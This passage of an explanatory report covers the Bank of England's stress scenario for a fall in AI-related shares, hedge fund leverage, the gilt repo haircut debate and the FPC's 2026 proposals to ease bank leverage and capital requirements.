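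Bank staff chose the 45% fall in share prices as a starting assumption, so it could already include the effect of forced selling. For example, bad news about AI might justify a 30% fall, and forced selling by leveraged funds might increase it to 45%. A 45% fall would have the same effect on household wealth whatever caused it. If the news alone justified a 45% fall, and forced selling made it a quarter larger, the total would be 56%, which the 2025 stress test would still just cover.

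The scenario leaves out the damage that rapid selling could do in other markets. The ratio of government debt to GDP rises, but the markets for US government bonds and gilts continue to work well. The Bank acknowledged that the consequences for financial stability "could have been more significant" if those markets had come under pressure. The scenario is therefore little help in judging whether leveraged funds would cause such pressure.

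Bailey told MPs that the banking system is the "ultimate provider of liquidity" to leveraged investors. In a fast crash, hedge funds and companies might all want cash from banks in the same week, when the banks are also worried about losses on their existing loans. Even a bank with enough capital to survive can make the crash worse by lending less.

The Bank's simulations of hedge funds that hold both shares and gilts are better suited to the problem, but the July report presents them separately from the AI scenario. The Bank would get a better answer by combining the two, for example by simulating how these funds would respond if the scenario's first 20% fall happened in a single week.

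Even so, the Bank reasonably judged that a fall in shares alone would be unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly. Most share owners have not borrowed, the banks have a good deal of capital, and UK households and companies have fairly low debts by past standards. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 also did little damage elsewhere. But the Bank's judgement covers only a fall in shares "in isolation". The committee was more concerned about several weaknesses causing trouble at the same time, and by November that concern had grown.

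### Estimates from elsewhere

In an article for The Economist in October 2025, Gita Gopinath, formerly the second most senior official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), instead considered a fall as large as the dot-com crash. She estimated that American households would lose more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. Lower consumer spending would take about two percentage points off US growth, even before companies cut their investment.

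Her total is close to the Bank's 2.2 points for the UK, but most of it comes from American shareholders spending less. In the Bank's scenario, the largest part of the damage to the UK comes from more expensive credit, and lower share prices account for only 0.8 points. The difference makes sense, since Americans own far more American shares than the British do.

In January 2026, the IMF estimated that a moderate correction in AI shares, together with tighter financial conditions, would reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. This is much smaller than the Bank's figure, mainly because the IMF assumed a smaller fall in share prices and its estimate covers the whole world, including many countries with little exposure to AI.

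In November, the ECB addressed the gap in the Bank's scenario more directly. It said euro area banks were in a strong position to absorb shocks, but warned that a fall in AI-related assets could still affect them through their links with investment funds and other non-banks, even if they held few of those assets themselves.

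## What regulators have done, and the dispute over bank rules

In July 2026 the FPC promised to keep watching the rise in borrowing against shares and advised firms to understand their own positions. It did not propose a limit on that borrowing. The Bank of England wanted investors and brokers to learn from the sell-off of summer 2024 and better manage their own risks from leveraged ETFs.

This advice could do some good, because a prime broker that learns its client has the same position at three other banks can ask for more margin. The Bank has also begun to publish more aggregate figures on positions in core UK markets, as Nathanaël Benjamin told the Treasury Committee on 14 July, so that firms can see how crowded a trade has become. But a fund may understand the danger and still borrow, because other investors bear most of the damage from forced selling.

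On the same day as the warning, the FPC proposed to reduce the capital that large banks must hold against their total lending. Central Banking's *BoE proposes lower bank leverage ratio amid rising market risks* covered the proposal alongside the warning. Banks provide most of the leverage that hedge funds use, and some of the committee's own members asked whether the proposal could increase it.

### Who could limit borrowing against shares

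The FPC can direct the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks, to change certain capital requirements. It can only recommend action on most other matters. The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates markets and fund managers, must follow its recommendations or explain why they have not.

| Tool | What it does | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
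| Supervision of prime brokers | pushes banks to demand more margin or information from risky clients | the PRA for banks in the UK, US agencies for American banks |
| Minimum margin on share purchases | caps what a fund can borrow for each pound of its own | the Federal Reserve, for loans by American brokers |
| Bank capital requirements | limit banks' total lending, or make it more expensive | the FPC and PRA in the UK |
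| Leverage limits on funds | cap a fund's total exposure | the FCA, for funds with UK-authorised managers |

Since 1974 the Federal Reserve has required customers of American brokers to put up half the price of the shares they buy. Large hedge funds can often borrow more than half the price, through swaps or through accounts in which the broker sets margin according to the estimated risk of the whole portfolio.

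UK supervisors can raise capital requirements for individual banks. Bailey told MPs that they do this to banks that manage risk badly, and can do it to banks with concentrated risks. Raising the countercyclical capital buffer would do little about a loan to a Cayman Islands fund that buys American shares, because the buffer covers losses on banks' UK exposures.

Most of the funds and many of their lenders are outside the UK. If the PRA made London banks require 35% margin on chip shares while New York brokers required 25%, a fund with $100 million could hold about $286 million of shares through London or $400 million through New York. It would probably move its business to New York. The London bank would be safer, but the fund would still have just as many shares to sell in a crash.

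### The Financial Stability Board's recommendations

International rules could reduce this problem. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, regulators and finance ministries from the main economies, published nine recommendations on leverage outside the banking system in July 2025. It asked authorities to:

- monitor leverage, fill gaps in their data and publish more of what they collect
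- choose measures for the risks they find in core markets, such as minimum haircuts, central clearing or limits on funds' leverage
- make banks manage their exposure to leveraged clients properly, and improve what those clients tell their lenders
- treat similar risks alike, and cooperate across borders.

Better disclosure to lenders addresses the weakness that Archegos exposed, when each bank saw only its own trades. But the FSB's recommendations are not binding, and each country chooses its own measures because the FSB did not set a common leverage limit.

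The UK has run its system-wide exercises, published more data and consulted on gilt repo, but sharing data between countries has been harder. Bailey, who also chairs the FSB, told the Treasury Committee that this data sharing was "not as good as it needs to be" and that an FSB working group was trying to improve it. He said it matters for gilts because some of their biggest moves in 2025 came when funds faced margin calls in other markets.

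### The argument over gilt repo

The UK's most developed proposals on hedge fund leverage concern government bonds. In September 2025 the Bank published a discussion paper on making the gilt repo market more resilient. Its two main ideas were a minimum haircut on repo loans and more central clearing, in which a clearing house stands between borrower and lender and collects margin from both. Neither would limit borrowing against shares, but a minimum haircut would leave funds that hold both shares and gilts with less debt to unwind after a loss.

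Stephen Blyth, an external member of the FPC and former repo trader, argued at the hearing for a minimum haircut. He said a fund can borrow without limit if there is no haircut. Bailey added that margin demands rise more sharply in volatile markets when there is no constant minimum.

Hedge funds argue that a haircut would raise the cost of holding gilts, so they would buy fewer and trading would become harder. The funds have become important buyers as pension funds have stepped back, and Bailey acknowledged that the new market structure had allowed governments to issue much more debt. Some respondents told the Bank that clearing would not work as it does in the United States, because the gilt market has a different structure. Others pointed out that repo is usually one part of a larger set of trades, so a fund with no haircut on its gilts may still have put up margin on the matching futures.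 Benjamin accepted this point and said the Bank should look at the total cost.

The basis trade described earlier earned 5% on £20 million of the fund's own money. A 1% haircut on the £1 billion of gilts would require the fund to put in another £10 million, cutting the return to 3.3%, ignoring a small saving in interest. To earn 5% again, the fund would need a gap of 0.15% between gilt and futures prices, instead of 0.1%.

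Blyth thought funds would accept lower returns, and that this was "the right place for the cost". The industry's argument holds only if enough funds leave the market to widen the gap, which would make gilts slightly cheaper and government borrowing slightly more expensive. Yuan Yang, a Labour MP, suggested neither side had much quantitative evidence. Blyth replied that he had seen none showing that a well-chosen haircut would disrupt the market. He also called the warning about funding costs "a very effective lobbying argument", and admitted he would have made it in his old job.

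Benjamin told MPs that doing nothing was "not really an option" and promised an update on the Bank's thinking in its next stability report. The Bank now plans an update in 2027 on possible policies, according to MLex's *UK financial sector to see update on gilt repo reforms in 2027*.

### The case against limits on funds

Limits on hedge funds' borrowing against shares would face further objections. The industry's trade bodies, including the Alternative Investment Management Association and the Managed Funds Association, have long argued that leverage alone is a poor measure of risk. If regulators capped a fund's total positions at three times its own money, a fund with $100 million that held $200 million of shares and had sold another $200 million short would break the limit. A fund with the same capital that held $290 million of shares and no hedge would comply, although a 10% fall in the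 market would cost it $29 million and might cost the first fund almost nothing.

The funds can also argue that their lenders already have good reason to control the risk, and that hedge funds help other investors by buying when prices fall. In the autumn of 2026, funds cut their positions quickly without causing serious trouble for the UK financial system, which gives their case some support.

These are good arguments against a single crude cap, but weaker ones against higher margins on concentrated positions. Hedges can fail when many funds hold the same shares, and a prime broker competing for clients may ask for too little margin, as Credit Suisse did with Archegos.

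### What the FPC proposed for banks

A bank's leverage ratio is its capital divided by its total exposures, with no adjustment for risk. A bank with a ratio of 4% has exposures of 25 times its capital. A lower ratio therefore means more leverage, whereas for a hedge fund a higher leverage figure does. The rule matters for hedge funds because other capital rules treat repo loans as low-risk, so the leverage ratio is often the limit on how much repo a bank can do.

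The requirement for each bank currently has three parts: a minimum of 3.25%, 35% of any buffer the bank must hold because of its systemic importance, and 35% of its countercyclical buffer. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) proposed to abolish the countercyclical part and raise the systemic part to 50% of the systemic buffer. The minimum would fall to 3%, but banks would hold a new buffer of 0.25% that the FPC could release in a crisis.

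The table applies these rules to three invented banks. The countercyclical rate is an average across the countries where each bank lends.

| Bank | Systemic buffer | Countercyclical rate | Requirement now | Proposed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK mortgage lender | 2% | 2% | 4.65% | 4.25% | −0.40 |
| International bank | 2% | 0.6% | 4.16% | 4.25% | +0.09 |
| Bank serving financial markets | none | 0.6% | 3.46% | 3.25% | −0.21 |

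Domestic lenders such as Lloyds, NatWest, Nationwide and Santander UK stood to gain the most, according to FStech's *Bank of England plans to ease bank capital requirements*. Retail Banker International reported that one part of the requirement would rise for HSBC, Barclays and Standard Chartered, which have larger investment banks. The FPC estimated that the ratio large banks must maintain would fall by about 0.2 percentage points overall, after allowing for the capital they need to pass its stress tests.

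The Bank's main reason was to correct an anomaly. In 2019 the FPC decided to raise the normal countercyclical buffer from 1% to 2%. The PRA reduced other risk-weighted requirements to compensate, but no one made a matching change to the leverage ratio. For a bank that lends only in the UK, this added 0.35 percentage points to the leverage requirement, close to the cut for the mortgage lender in the table. No other country has a countercyclical part in its leverage ratio. The Bank also thought this part poorly suited to banks that mainly serve financial markets, because it depends on where a bank lends to households and companies.

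### Whether it would feed hedge fund borrowing

The anomaly explains the cut for domestic lenders better than it explains the cut for the third bank in the table. Blyth drew a similar distinction at the Treasury Committee. He said the FPC had agreed unanimously to fix the problem for domestic banks, but the package also slightly reduced requirements for some other institutions, which could lead them to provide more leverage to markets.

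According to the Bank of England, most FPC members thought the benefits of the package outweighed the costs and expected it to have only a small effect on leverage in financial markets. Some members believed the committee would probably need extra measures for certain firms important to core UK markets. The committee agreed to study the question further before its September meeting.

Randall Kroszner, an external member and former Federal Reserve governor, told MPs that a change of 0.2 points did not seem material. The arithmetic supports him. A bank with £20 billion of capital could increase its maximum exposures by less than 5%, from £444 billion at a ratio of 4.5% to £465 billion at 4.3%. By comparison, hedge funds' prime brokerage balances grew by around 40% in a year under the existing rules.

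The effect could be larger if banks put most of the extra capacity into one line of business. If this bank already lent hedge funds £50 billion and lent them the whole extra £21 billion, its lending to them would rise by about 40%. Some respondents to the Bank's capital review argued that a further cut in the leverage ratio would encourage repo lending to non-banks, which needs little capital under the risk-weighted rules, more than loans to productive businesses.

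Bailey said the committee had debated at length whether to tackle leverage through bank rules or market rules, and that he preferred market rules. Kroszner and Blyth also favoured tools such as haircuts. Their preference makes sense, because a bank's leverage ratio does not stop any one fund from borrowing heavily. But the committee proposed to loosen the bank rule before it had settled on a market rule, and the market rules under discussion cover gilts, not shares.

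When MPs asked about AI, Blyth told Bobby Dean, a Liberal Democrat, that many leveraged hedge funds had been buying AI shares through derivatives or with loans from prime brokers. This was firmer than the market intelligence in the July report, but he gave no figures. He called the growth in prime brokerage "remarkable" and said it would make the bursting of a bubble more damaging, but would not say whether a burst was now closer. Asked whether the Bank was ready for a fall in share prices that disrupted the gilt market, Bailey said it had many more tools than before and would use them if necessary.

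### The wider dispute over bank capital

Banks must also meet a requirement based on risk-weighted assets, in which safer loans count for less. They need enough capital to meet the higher of the two requirements. Suppose a bank has £1 trillion of exposures, a risk-weighted requirement of 13% and a leverage ratio requirement of 4.25%. If its exposures have an average risk weight of 30%, it needs £39 billion under the risk-weighted requirement and £42.5 billion under the leverage ratio, so cutting only the risk-weighted requirement would not reduce the capital it needs. If the average risk weight is 40%, the risk-weighted requirement rises to £52 billion, and the leverage ratio no longer affects how much capital the bank needs.

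Average risk weights have fallen over the past decade, so the leverage ratio now restricts more banks. The industry told the Bank of England that risk weights had fallen because banks had left risky businesses and made more mortgage loans, and that the leverage ratio now discourages safe lending. Opponents replied that regulators can misjudge risk, and that a simple ratio is meant to guard against such mistakes. The Bank partly agreed with both sides. It found that banks' assets had become less risky, but that complex and opaque lending had grown, including lending that supports non-banks.

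John Glen, a Conservative MP, put the banks' case to the witnesses. Some banks had told the committee that their capital requirements were 1.9 percentage points higher than those of their American competitors. Kroszner called such comparisons "more of an art than a science", and the size of the gap depends heavily on how one adjusts for differences between the two systems. The Bank scales up UK risk-weighted assets by around 30% to make them comparable, but some respondents suggested 4% to 6%. A bank with £13 of capital for every £100 of UK risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 10% after the Bank's adjustment, and about 12.4% if the adjustment is 5%.

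Critics of looser rules pointed out that the FPC's 13% benchmark was already towards the low end of academic estimates of the best level of capital. They expected banks to pay out much of any capital freed by the change. Chris Coghlan, a Liberal Democrat MP, reminded Bailey that banks had made the same case for deregulation before 2008. Bailey said this history influenced him a great deal. He also rejected the idea that banks have a fixed "lump of capital" to lend from, saying they are profitable enough to build more by keeping their earnings.

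The Bank found no evidence that banks were holding back loans to protect their capital. That weakens the argument that lower capital requirements would lead to much more lending, although they might make borrowing a little cheaper. The argument for treating domestic banks consistently does not depend on whether lending would increase.

### Decisions in the autumn

The FPC was due to consider its study of market leverage on 25 September. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reported that the committee had kept the countercyclical buffer at 2% and that it thought linked shocks had become more likely.

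HM Treasury welcomed the leverage proposals in its *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), a letter to Bailey dated 28 October, and asked the committee to deliver its reforms "as quickly as possible". The Treasury also asked for further proposals on overlapping requirements for domestic lending and supported the FPC's work on risks outside the banks.

On 26 November the FPC announced that it had completed its capital review. The new proposals would lower major banks' Tier 1 requirements, which banks meet mainly with shareholders' money, by about 0.5% of risk-weighted assets in normal times, according to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). For the bank in the earlier example with a 40% risk weight, that would free £2 billion for lending, dividends or share buybacks. The PRA will consult on lower requirements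 for domestic lending, and the two bodies plan more proposals in 2027 to discourage banks from holding more capital than the rules require. But the FPC warned that cutting requirements "much further would risk financial instability", Financial News reported.

The FPC appears not to have dropped the leverage ratio proposal after the September study, since the Treasury was still urging the committee to deliver it a month later. It is less clear whether the committee added the safeguards that some members had wanted, because Morningstar's account of the November package covers only the risk-weighted requirements.

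The relief may not lead banks to trade more gilts, which was one of its possible benefits. On 1 December, Alexander (2026) reported in *UK leverage ratio relief may not boost gilts intermediation* that an industry panel thought the gilt market needed other measures as government debt rises. If banks used the spare capacity elsewhere, hedge funds' borrowing would increase if it went to more loans against shares, but not if it went to mortgages.
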